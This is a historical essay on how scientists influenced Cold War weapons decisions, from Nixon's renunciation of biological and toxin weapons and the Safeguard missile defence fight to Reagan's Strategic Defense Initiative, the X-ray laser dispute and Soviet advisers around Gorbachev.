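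It is even harder to say what Meselson's papers changed in 1969, because Laird had asked for the review and PSAC's panel reached the same conclusion as Meselson through official channels. Some of Meselson's advice may also have been mainly about the Geneva Protocol. A letter he received in July (preserved with Swyter 1969) advised that "the paper for Henry" should focus on the Protocol and only touch on military capabilities. Meselson gave Kissinger much of the credit for making every department argue both for and against each option, so that officials couldn't settle the matter before it reached Nixon.

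The evidence for Meselson's influence is better on toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, though chemists can make some of them too. Nixon hadn't mentioned toxins in November. The American stock was small, mainly 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a poison meant to incapacitate. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to have toxins however they were made, while the State Department wanted to renounce them all. In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge preferred a compromise that would let the Pentagon develop toxins made by ordinary chemistry.

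In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, going further than his science adviser had recommended. Meselson had argued for this in a paper, and he says Kissinger later told him that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. That section quoted a journalist who had asked in a newspaper editorial how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. If Meselson's memory is right, his paper changed the decision, but through a journalist's point about politics. Members of Congress had also complained that the November statement left toxins out, so Nixon had other reasons to renounce them.

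### Why the military lost so little

Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". They were also awkward to use in battle. Infected soldiers may keep fighting for days before they fall ill, and a change in the wind can carry the disease to the attacker's own side. The review found no compelling military advantage in having them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

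Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just as it had finally succeeded, as Jonathan Tucker pointed out in *Biological warfare*, his Issues in Science and Technology review of a history of the programme. Field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale, and Tucker thought officials feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". This makes Meselson's argument look better than the official one. Biological weapons could work, but they added little to what a nuclear power could already do and would be far more useful to a country without nuclear weapons.

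The military also kept what it was using. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon retained chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from his renunciation. He also allowed research into offensive biological methods where defence required it. Laird had insisted that officials stop saying "chemical and biological warfare", because the term combined two separate programmes. Separating them made it easier to give up biological weapons while defending the chemical programme.

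Nobody had to abandon a settled policy either. National Security Council staff had told the review's participants that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. Nixon also expected credit for the decision. The day after it, he had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson couldn't have achieved it. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in their memoirs, which suggests that they didn't see it as a great sacrifice.

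Unlike a test ban, the renunciation didn't depend on trusting Moscow. This was fortunate, because the 1972 treaty banning possession of biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. A Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had also kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

Historians disagree about which scientists deserve credit. *Scientists at War* (Hymans, 2016), a review of a book by the historian Sarah Bridger, reports her finding that patient prodding by DuBridge and others led Nixon to support the Geneva Protocol. That is plausible, but the secretary of defense was pushing in the same direction.

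### The technical case against missile defence

Scientists had been losing the argument over missile defence inside the government since before Nixon took office. In January 1967 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, brought past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. None recommended a defence against a Soviet attack. Johnson was under pressure from Republicans, including Nixon, who said the Soviets were ahead. In September McNamara announced a smaller system, Sentinel, and justified it mainly as a defence against China.

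Sentinel would use large radars to track incoming warheads and two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor to destroy them. The long-range Spartan would carry a warhead about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and explode above the atmosphere. The short-range Sprint would destroy any incoming warheads that got past Spartan, a few seconds before they landed.

In March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in Scientific American how an attacker could defeat a missile defence system. Garwin was a physicist at IBM who had also advised the government for years. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release many empty ones with it. The defenders then have to shoot at every balloon or guess which one holds the warhead.

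Suppose the defence has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker sends ten warheads. Without decoys, the defence can fire ten interceptors at each warhead, and almost certainly none will get through. If each warhead travels with nine decoy balloons, there are 100 objects and one interceptor for each, so on average two warheads survive. With 19 balloons per warhead, half the objects face no interceptor. Each warhead then has a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed (0.5 × 0.8), and on average six survive.

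| Decoys per warhead | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 200 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 49 | 500 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

When each warhead comes with 19 balloons, the defence needs another 100 interceptors to get back to two surviving warheads, while the attacker needed only another 100 balloons. An attacker with plenty of missiles can do the same with extra warheads, which is called saturation. Extra warheads cost more than balloons, but the defence can't counter them by getting better at spotting decoys.

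The defenders could wait until the air slowed the balloons and revealed the warheads, but by then they would have only seconds left, and each Sprint battery could protect only a small area. The radars were also vulnerable, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, creating a cloud that can absorb or bend radar waves. Even the defence's own nuclear interceptors could help blind them. An attacker could also aim at the radars first, because they were few and much more fragile than underground missile silos, and the interceptors couldn't work without them.

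The argument was weaker in China's case, because China hadn't yet tested an intercontinental missile and might have taken years to make convincing decoys. But Garwin and Bethe thought that a country able to build such missiles could also find simple ways to protect them.

### Safeguard and the Senate

The public first objected to Sentinel because the Army planned to put its nuclear interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, starting with places like Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and residents feared an accidental explosion. Von Hippel describes how their protests interested members of Congress, who could then learn about the technical problems from Garwin and Bethe's article. The political opposition to Sentinel greatly improved the scientists' chances of being heard.

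At a meeting on 5 March 1969, which DuBridge attended, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard described missile defence as a complex problem with "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", according to minutes of the National Security Council (1969). Nine days later, Nixon nevertheless decided to go ahead with the system he had inherited. He renamed it Safeguard, moved the interceptors away from the cities, and made their main job protecting the silos of American Minuteman missiles from a surprise attack.

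The shift from defending cities to defending missiles answered part of the scientists' case. Even a few warheads getting through would be disastrous for cities, but a defence of missiles only has to save enough of them to retaliate. Sprint's short range also mattered less when the target was a concrete silo. But Safeguard used Sentinel's components, so it still depended on a few fragile radars, and the Soviets could still send more warheads than it had interceptors.

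When senators asked Packard which independent scientists he had consulted, he named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had served on PSAC. Panofsky then testified that he opposed Safeguard and that he and Packard had only talked informally after meeting by chance at an airport. Packard seems to have been more interested in using Panofsky's name than in getting his advice. By contrast, Meselson's airport meeting had led to papers that Kissinger's staff read and marked up.

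Bethe, Herbert York, James Killian and other experienced government advisers also criticised missile defence before the Senate. Edward Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner supported Safeguard, so senators could cite a famous physicist on either side. Dean Acheson and Paul Nitze, who had both backed the hydrogen bomb, joined the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in forming the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy, which lobbied for Safeguard.

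On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop spending on Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, although it would have failed on a tie anyway. Another amendment, to permit research but not deployment, lost 51 to 49. The scientists had lost, but Nixon now knew that he might not get money for a larger system.

### Wohlstetter against Rathjens

Much of the argument over Safeguard was about how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that about a quarter would. Wohlstetter thought it would be nearer 5 per cent. They disagreed about the strength of the silos, the power of Soviet warheads and whether the Soviets could quickly replace missiles that failed.

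Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference. Suppose 1,500 Soviet warheads attack 1,000 silos, and 80 per cent of the warheads work. (These are round numbers, not the ones that either man used.) If a working warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, each warhead sent has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8). The Soviets can send two warheads to 500 silos and one to each of the others:

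- Of the 500 silos facing one warhead, 36 per cent survive, or 180.
- Of the 500 silos facing two warheads, 13 per cent survive (0.36 × 0.36), or about 65.

In total, 245 missiles survive, about a quarter. Suppose instead that the silos are weaker or the warheads bigger, so that a working warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and that the Soviets can see which missiles fail and replace them. Their 1,200 working warheads can then hit every silo once and 200 of them twice. Only about 40 missiles survive, or 4 per cent.

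Wohlstetter complained to the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for this kind of analysis, about how his opponents had used numbers. In 1971 its committee largely sided with him and criticised Rathjens and others for serious errors. Rathjens and his allies had refused to take part, objecting that the committee was checking selected calculations and ignoring whether Safeguard would work.

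They had a point, because even if the silos were as vulnerable as Wohlstetter said, the United States also had missiles on submarines, which the Soviets couldn't find and destroy in one attack. Rathjens had also argued that a few months of extra Soviet missile production could cancel out the protection Safeguard offered. Wohlstetter thought the system could still help against the attack he expected, but his survival figure alone wasn't enough to show that. The committee's criticism still hurt the scientists, because they had asked senators to trust them on technical grounds.

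### Did the scientists' ideas lead to the 1972 treaty?

In May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler argues that the idea behind the treaty came from an American epistemic community of scientists and strategists. Its members believed that missile defences made an arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. In Adler's account, this belief then spread to the Soviet Union.

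Soviet leaders changed their minds about missile defence. When McNamara made the argument against it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it and said that defensive weapons were moral. By the end of 1970, Soviet negotiators were proposing an agreement to limit missile defences. Between those dates, American and Soviet scientists had discussed the subject at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings of scientists on nuclear war, and in a study group organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel reports that Millionshchikov later credited these talks with producing the treaty.

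Millionshchikov had helped run the talks, though, and had an obvious reason to think the talks mattered. The Soviets had also seen the United States start building a system that might be better than theirs. Limiting defences would stop that system, whether or not Soviet leaders accepted the theory. To show that the scientists persuaded those leaders, historians would need records of them or their staff using the argument privately before the Soviet position changed.

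On the American side, Nixon could have reached the same agreement without accepting the scientists' theory. Safeguard had barely survived in the Senate, and the State Department's volume on Nixon's national security policy describes his defence plans as conflicting with a worsening economy and a tightening budget. Von Hippel himself writes that the administration "saw the writing on the wall" and decided to trade Safeguard away. Nixon wanted limits on Soviet missiles in return, and he got a temporary agreement on them at the same summit.

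But cost and Congress explain only why Nixon was willing to stop, not why he agreed to the treaty's terms. He could have cancelled Safeguard without a treaty, or signed a short-term agreement that left both countries free to start again. The treaty he signed had no end date and banned nationwide defences. Its preamble stated that limits on missile defence would help curb the race in offensive weapons, which was nearly the same argument the scientists had made. The scientists also contributed to the opposition in Congress, where senators used what Garwin, Bethe and others had told them.

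Adler is therefore probably right that the treaty embodied the experts' ideas, but his claim is weaker if he means that those ideas caused it. Some limit on missile defence was likely by 1972 without them, because neither government could expect much from its own system. The ideas gave both governments a reason to make the limit permanent and to see it as a shared gain. The experts' prediction about the arms race did not come true in the short run, since each country was on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles. The only American missile defence site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day.

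DuBridge had access to Nixon throughout 1969, so access can't explain why Nixon accepted scientists' advice on biological weapons but not on missile defence. The clearest difference is how useful each weapon was to him. Biological weapons brought him criticism and little benefit, and the secretary of defense wanted to give them up. Safeguard gave him something to bargain with, and it had the support of the Pentagon and an organised group of outside experts.

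### The end of PSAC

Safeguard and the supersonic transport were the two programmes that turned Nixon against his science advisers. The transport was a government-funded passenger aircraft designed to fly faster than sound. In 1969 Garwin, by then a member of PSAC, led a confidential White House review that recommended ending the project, but Nixon continued it. In 1970 Garwin testified against it in Congress, using public information and without disclosing his panel's report. Congress ended the funding in March 1971.

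Many in the White House thought this was disloyal. Garwin owed some of his authority to a seat the president had given him, and he had used that authority to help defeat the president's programme. Nixon also had a reason to stop telling advisers what he was considering if they might later testify against him. Garwin's supporters could answer that he was a citizen with expert knowledge, and that Congress was entitled to that knowledge when deciding how to spend public money.

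After his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee and didn't replace them. In 1973 he abolished the White House science office. The official reason was to simplify the president's staff, and he did cut other offices too. But in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger (2011) concludes that he dismantled the science advisory system because a few advisers had opposed him in "very public and persuasive ways".

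By then, Bridger writes, the advisers were under attack from both the administration and antiwar protesters, who saw them as complicit in the Vietnam War. Some had already left. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, helped design an electronic barrier in Vietnam, hoping it would calm the war. He quietly resigned when military leaders used it to escalate the fighting instead, but his resignation had no visible effect on the war.

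Hymans suggests that as scientists disagreed more with the government's basic direction, it listened to them less, which led them to disagree more openly. Bridger thinks that elite scientists also became easier to ignore over the longer term, because defence research spread to new companies and less famous universities where the government could find expertise. Hymans isn't convinced, since the elite universities still trained many of the people who worked in those places. Nixon's anger accounts for the abolition in 1973 more directly than either explanation.

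Nixon gave the job of science adviser to the director of the National Science Foundation, who dealt with civilian research, and left military questions to the National Security Council. He lost a group of scientists who could see secret information, had no weapons budget to protect and could tell him that the Pentagon was wrong. PSAC's panel on biological weapons had given this kind of advice in 1969. Bridger writes that the weaker advisory channels that followed drew more on people from the military and industry, and that administrations often expected them to approve decisions already made. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but PSAC did not return.

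Garwin had first given his advice on the supersonic transport privately, and Nixon had ignored it. His public testimony helped end the project within a year, so on that decision he had more influence as a witness than as an adviser. But all of PSAC suffered for it, including members who had kept their disagreements private.

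## Space-based missile defence in Washington and Moscow, 1982 to 1987

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them based in space, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to copy it, counter it or negotiate over it. Scientists in Washington and Moscow were therefore advising on the same technology at the same time, under very different political systems.

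### Teller's access to Reagan

Reagan had no equivalent of PSAC. Three months after taking office, he still had no science adviser, according to the Kirkus review of *Cardinal Choices*, Gregg Herken's history of the job. His budget director wanted to gut the White House science staff because "they'll only give us contrary advice". Reagan eventually chose George Keyworth, a Los Alamos physicist who admired Edward Teller.

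Reagan talked to Keyworth in 1981 about technology that could destroy missiles. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reports that Keyworth then appointed a task force that included Teller and David Packard, who had defended Safeguard in the Senate for Nixon. Teller also wrote directly to Reagan on 23 July 1982 about beam weapons in space. According to Westwick's *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008), the letter helped spark Reagan's interest in missile defence. A photographer's log at the Reagan Library (1982) records Teller and Reagan together in the Oval Office on 14 September, with Keyworth present.

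Accounts differ on how official reviewers advised Reagan about missile defence. Time reported that Keyworth's task force called the idea technically feasible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* calls a White House Science Council panel's advice lukewarm, and Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat* reports that a council study advised against using high-power lasers for missile defence. These accounts may all be accurate, because scientists can call a system possible in principle and still advise against building it.

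Few senior officials knew about the new policy until just before the speech. Keyworth learned of it only days ahead, which left no time for a proper technical review. Nixon's officials, by contrast, had spent six months studying biological weapons before he gave them up.

### How much Teller mattered

In *Scientists at War*, Bridger argues that Teller and a handful of colleagues persuaded Reagan to support the idea of a space-based defence. The journalist Robert Scheer was more specific in *The Whistle Blower*, an exchange of letters with a retired Air Force colonel. He wrote that the technological breakthrough Reagan hoped for was the X-ray laser, which Teller had promoted when the two met in 1982.

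Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own convictions and to the military. On a visit to the headquarters of North American air defence in 1979, Reagan was dismayed to learn that the country couldn't stop a single incoming missile. He had also heard two presentations from High Frontier, a project funded by the Heritage Foundation. Its plan was to orbit more than 400 satellites armed with existing technology, and it did not require Teller's laser. On 11 February 1983 missile defence came up at a White House meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose interest gave Reagan military backing. Hymans, who reviewed Bridger's book, doubts that anything scientists said could have made Reagan give up SDI. If he is right, Reagan may also have needed little persuading to start it.

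The fate of Teller's own project also suggests a limited role. The X-ray laser never got the budgets its designers had assumed, although Teller kept his access. In June 1985 he was due to see Reagan, supposedly "alone". In *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, Keyworth (1985) told the White House chief of staff that two other lasers at Livermore were the real breakthroughs and could show by 1988 or 1989 that SDI was feasible. According to History News Network, Keyworth feared that Teller, his old mentor, would dwell on "tentative developments" in the X-ray laser.

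Teller probably gave Reagan technical reasons to pursue something he already wanted, as PSAC had done for Eisenhower on the test ban. But Eisenhower also heard from Strauss and the Pentagon before he acted, while the physicists who opposed missile defence had no comparable way to reach Reagan before the speech.

### The X-ray laser

A laser works by pumping energy into a material until its atoms release radiation in step. Making X-rays this way takes enormous energy in a very short time, so physicists at Livermore used a nuclear bomb as the pump. The explosion would turn thin rods around the bomb into hot, electrically charged gas. X-rays travelling along each rod would trigger the release of more X-rays, and a narrow beam would leave the end of the rod just before the blast destroyed the device. The designers hoped to point each rod at a different missile. X-rays don't travel far through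 air, so the weapon would have to fire in space, at missiles that had already risen above the thick part of the atmosphere.

The hard part was making the beam bright enough, which depends on how little it spreads. Suppose a beam widens by one metre for every 20 kilometres it travels. After 1,000 kilometres it is 50 metres across, and most of its energy misses the missile. If the designers can narrow it to 5 metres, the same energy falls on a hundredth of the area, so the beam is 100 times as bright. These are round numbers, since the real ones were secret. Super-Excalibur, an idea that emerged in 1984, had a much higher brightness goal than Livermore's first design, Excalibur.

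### What Teller promised and what Woodruff wanted to correct

Roy Woodruff ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore from 1980, then served as its associate director for defence systems until he resigned in October 1985. He supported research on the X-ray laser but thought Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were overselling it. In a grievance quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), he accused them of making "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" to the country's highest policymakers.

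The dispute centred on three letters from Teller, one to Keyworth in December 1983 and two a year later to Paul Nitze, the arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Woodruff drafted corrections for Keyworth and Nitze, but Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the three letters with the laboratory's official statements at the time.

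| Subject | Teller's letters | Woodruff's unsent drafts | Livermore's official statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a 1983 test | Three measurements in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | "Solid qualitative agreement", a weaker claim | "Excellent quantitative agreement" on two measurements, qualitative on the third |
| Readiness | Ready for engineering | Not ready without more experiments | More data needed to judge whether a weapon was feasible |
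| Excalibur's brightness | Achievable in the foreseeable future | Not this century at current funding, but sooner with about $150 million a year | Similar dates to Teller's, assuming larger budgets |
| Super-Excalibur | Perhaps within a few years, with luck | Too little data to say | Brightness goal mentioned, with no date |

Teller's boldest claim was that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles entered its field of view. Woodruff's draft reply was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim.

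The official statements in the table weaken Woodruff's case because he wrote some of them himself, including the claim of "excellent" agreement, which he made in a January 1984 memo to Keyworth and others. GAO also found that the Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. But GAO used the laboratory's official position as its standard of comparison and didn't judge whether either man was right about the physics. Woodruff's case was strongest on the desk-sized weapon and on readiness. His successor agreed that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983, and told GAO that it still wasn't.

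The two men also had unequal access to officials. Teller could write to anyone in Washington as a private scientist, while Woodruff, who was responsible for the programme, had to defer to his director. Woodruff did meet Keyworth and went through Teller's letter with Nitze for about two hours, but he left nothing in writing. He never got to correct what McFarlane had read, or what Wood had told CIA director William Casey. Wood's briefing to Casey in April 1985 relied partly on test results that Livermore found to be wrong that summer.

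The X-ray laser never became a weapon. Batzel's defence was that everyone knew Teller was a "technical optimist". An Energy Department inquiry supported him to some extent, since the officials who had heard from Teller and Wood said they didn't feel misled, but people who have been misled often don't know it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO refused when a congressman demanded that it retract its report as biased towards Teller.

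### The physicists' study of 1987

The American Physical Society, the professional body for physicists, published its own study of directed-energy weapons in April 1987. The Harvard physicist Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, led it with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories. Their group had access to secret data and included specialists from the Air Force and the Sandia weapons laboratory, so supporters of SDI couldn't easily dismiss them as uninformed outsiders.

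The group found that chemical lasers, among the most advanced candidates, needed at least 100 times more power. Some other types had much further to go, and many of the basic physical ideas behind the X-ray laser still needed testing. Even in the best circumstances, the group concluded, it would take a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work and survive an attack. This conclusion was narrower and harder to rebut than a claim that the weapons couldn't work. In an interview that Bloembergen quoted in his reply in *Letters*, Teller complained that the society had refused to publish the arguments of scientists working on SDI alongside the report.

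The study's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of earlier criticism. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, writes that objections from Garwin and others made Congress increasingly sceptical. Congress limited SDI to research and development, and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It kept funding the programme after the study, though at less than Reagan requested. According to a separate GAO budget review, also titled *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), appropriations for 1984 to 1987 came to about $7.4 billion. SDI's managers later shifted their attention from beam weapons to small rocket interceptors. That fits the study's findings, but by then many in Washington already understood that beam weapons were a long way off.

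### Velikhov and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

Sceptics were closer to power in Moscow than in Washington. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist with experience of high-power lasers, was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. After Reagan's speech he chaired a commission on beam weapons, made up of scientists, officers and defence industry representatives. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the commission concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

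Velikhov also set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Space Research Institute, was one of his deputies. In 1983 the committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it hadn't, and its leaders visited Moscow that November. Von Hippel, the federation's chairman, recalled in Physics Today in 1989 that Velikhov told him he wanted to reopen the discussions of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that the Soviets would try to talk the Americans out of a defence.

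The Americans didn't know how well connected their hosts were. "We had never heard of Gorbachev," von Hippel recalled in an interview (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*). Velikhov had accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took over the Soviet leadership in March 1985.

Garwin taught the Soviet scientists about the weaknesses of the American proposals, including the vulnerability of big laser stations in orbit. In 1984 Sagdeev and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response". The Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply without building its own version, for example by adding decoys, spinning its missiles so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long, or using rockets that burned out sooner. In September 1985 Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy"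 in a magazine interview.

Yet Podvig's documents show that two months earlier, on 15 July 1985, his government had approved a matching programme. It covered a wide range of work on missile defences and space weapons, so that the country could be ready to deploy a layered defence after 1995. The defence industry had seen a chance to fund projects, many of which predated Reagan's speech. The sceptical studies didn't stop the programme and may even have helped it, because they recommended further research on beam weapons.

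Support for the programme faded over the next two years, after arms talks had resumed and officials had more confidence in countermeasures. One of its main projects was Skif, a planned laser battle station. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled those experiments on Skif's first test craft that might have looked like weapons tests, and the craft failed to reach orbit that May. In July the military and industry presented detailed plans for countermeasures, most of which used proven technology and cost relatively little. Von Hippel gives the scientists much of the credit for the phasing out of the Soviet programmes. Podvig's chronology suggests that the scientists had the right answer by 1984, but that it prevailed only when Gorbachev had an arms control policy that the programmes threatened.

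The scientists had also added to fears that space weapons could be used against targets on the ground, which made agreement harder. Sagdeev and Kokoshin's report devoted a chapter to the subject, and Gorbachev raised the danger in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. Some Americans shared the worry. Albert Latter, who had worked out how to hide nuclear tests in caverns, calculated with a colleague in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire.

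George Shultz, the secretary of state, considered keeping SDI but offering limits on space weapons that could hit ground targets. In March 1986 Garwin and two other physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee told the State Department that space weapons could do this but would be much less effective than nuclear missiles, so they saw no reason to negotiate about them separately. Their technical judgement was sensible. But Soviet officials judged weapons by what they could do, whatever Washington intended, and the advice helped rule out a possible compromise.

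### The test moratorium and the seismic stations

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He later extended the moratorium until February 1987. Reagan wouldn't join, and his officials said the United States still had to test warheads for new missiles and for Teller's X-ray laser, and that nobody could verify a halt.

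The technical case for verification had improved since the 1960s. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian seismic station's recording of a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 kilometres away. The explosion had happened during a distant earthquake, which masked it at the low frequencies seismologists normally used. At higher frequencies, the earthquake's signal was much weaker and the explosion stood out clearly.

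Velikhov suggested that private groups could do the monitoring if the American government wouldn't. In May 1986 he signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, less than two months later (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*).

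The speed mattered because, when Velikhov briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, many members disliked letting foreigners monitor a secret site. Gorbachev asked him afterwards whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov apologised and said that the Americans were already there. The story comes from Velikhov, who told it to von Hippel, so it may be embellished. But Velikhov clearly had unusual access, since he could bring the Americans in first and then explain it to Gorbachev in person.

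In Washington, the stations helped opponents of testing in Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide, recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he set up a display about them outside the House chamber so that members would pass it on their way to vote. In August 1986 the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate didn't agree to a halt until 1992.

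### Gorbachev unties the package

At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but only as part of a package that would confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to "untie the package" and seek a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

A popular account credits Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months before. At a Moscow forum that February, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov criticised SDI, predicted that it would collapse under its own weight, and argued that the Soviet Union should not tie cuts in long-range missiles to it. Westwick calls the story of his influence "mythology". Sakharov had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968, and Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989.

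The documents support Westwick. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memo. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, followed its arguments closely, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Those arguments were mainly political. Yakovlev wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, who would need a dramatic offer to sign anything before he left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe. He had also studied the recent visit of a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, who had told Soviet officials that the package was blocking progress.

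Soviet scientists still seem to have made the decision easier. Yakovlev implied that concessions wouldn't harm Soviet security, which was believable only if SDI posed no early threat to Soviet missiles. Velikhov's commission and Sagdeev's studies had supported that assessment for years, and the Politburo had ordered faster work on countermeasures right after Reykjavik. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

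### Evangelista on centralised states

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) compares how scientists and other disarmament campaigners affected Soviet policy before and after the Soviet system opened up. Evangelista argues that experts struggle to gain access to policymaking in a centralised state, because only a few people at the top can change policy and outsiders have no independent way to press them. But once persuaded, those few can act quickly. When Soviet politics became freer after 1989, the campaigners could speak and organise more easily but had less success in getting their policies carried out.

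In July 1961, Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans and endanger the disarmament talks. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev replied in a speech at dinner that scientists should leave politics to the politicians, and that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Despite his standing as a bomb designer, Sakharov had no legislature or free press to turn to. The tests went ahead, and he went back to work on the bombs.

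Velikhov advised the Soviet government 25 years later and got American seismologists into Kazakhstan within weeks. The political system had changed little by 1986, so the leader best explains the different result. Khrushchev wanted to test nuclear weapons, while Gorbachev wanted to stop the arms race and already trusted Velikhov. Centralisation made it easier for each leader to carry out what he wanted, but it didn't determine what he wanted. Chinese advisers on AI would likewise depend on their leader's preferences.

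The Soviet state did not always move quickly either, even under Gorbachev. He approved the matching programme in 1985, and through early 1986 he was still trying to appease the military and the defence industry. He could act more freely only after he replaced much of the Defence Ministry's leadership in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo the next year. When Shevardnadze finally dropped the link between SDI and long-range missiles in 1989, he did so without approval from the agencies that normally set arms control positions.

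The United States fits Evangelista's argument in some ways. The NRDC's project needed only modest help from Washington, and whether it got that help depended on middle-ranking officials following routine procedures. Evangelista notes that export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, while visas for Soviet scientists ran into trouble. On SDI, however, a president and a few advisers announced a major policy almost as abruptly as a Soviet leader might have. Decision-making became decentralised only afterwards, when Congress could restrict the programme but not end it.

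The test-ban campaigners took six years longer to persuade Congress than to persuade Gorbachev, but the American halt to testing lasted. Gorbachev ended the Soviet moratorium after 18 months. The American halt became law in October 1992, and the next president, Bill Clinton, chose to continue it. Evangelista gives much of the credit for Clinton's decision to von Hippel, Paine and the NRDC physicist Thomas Cochran, whose influence in Washington was growing while their former partners in Moscow were losing theirs.

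## Studies of many decisions, and the limits of the nuclear comparison

Historians often study the hydrogen bomb, the test ban and Star Wars, partly because famous scientists quarrelled over them. Most decisions are less dramatic, and advice may work differently in them. Political scientists and economists have studied large numbers of decisions, so a few famous cases can't dominate the results. None of this research is specifically about scientists who advise on weapons, but several studies test explanations that the famous cases suggest.

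### Hawkish advisers and American presidents

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings at which American presidents discussed foreign policy with advisers between 1947 and 1988. The records contain 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people. Coders found 950 decisions about adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative.

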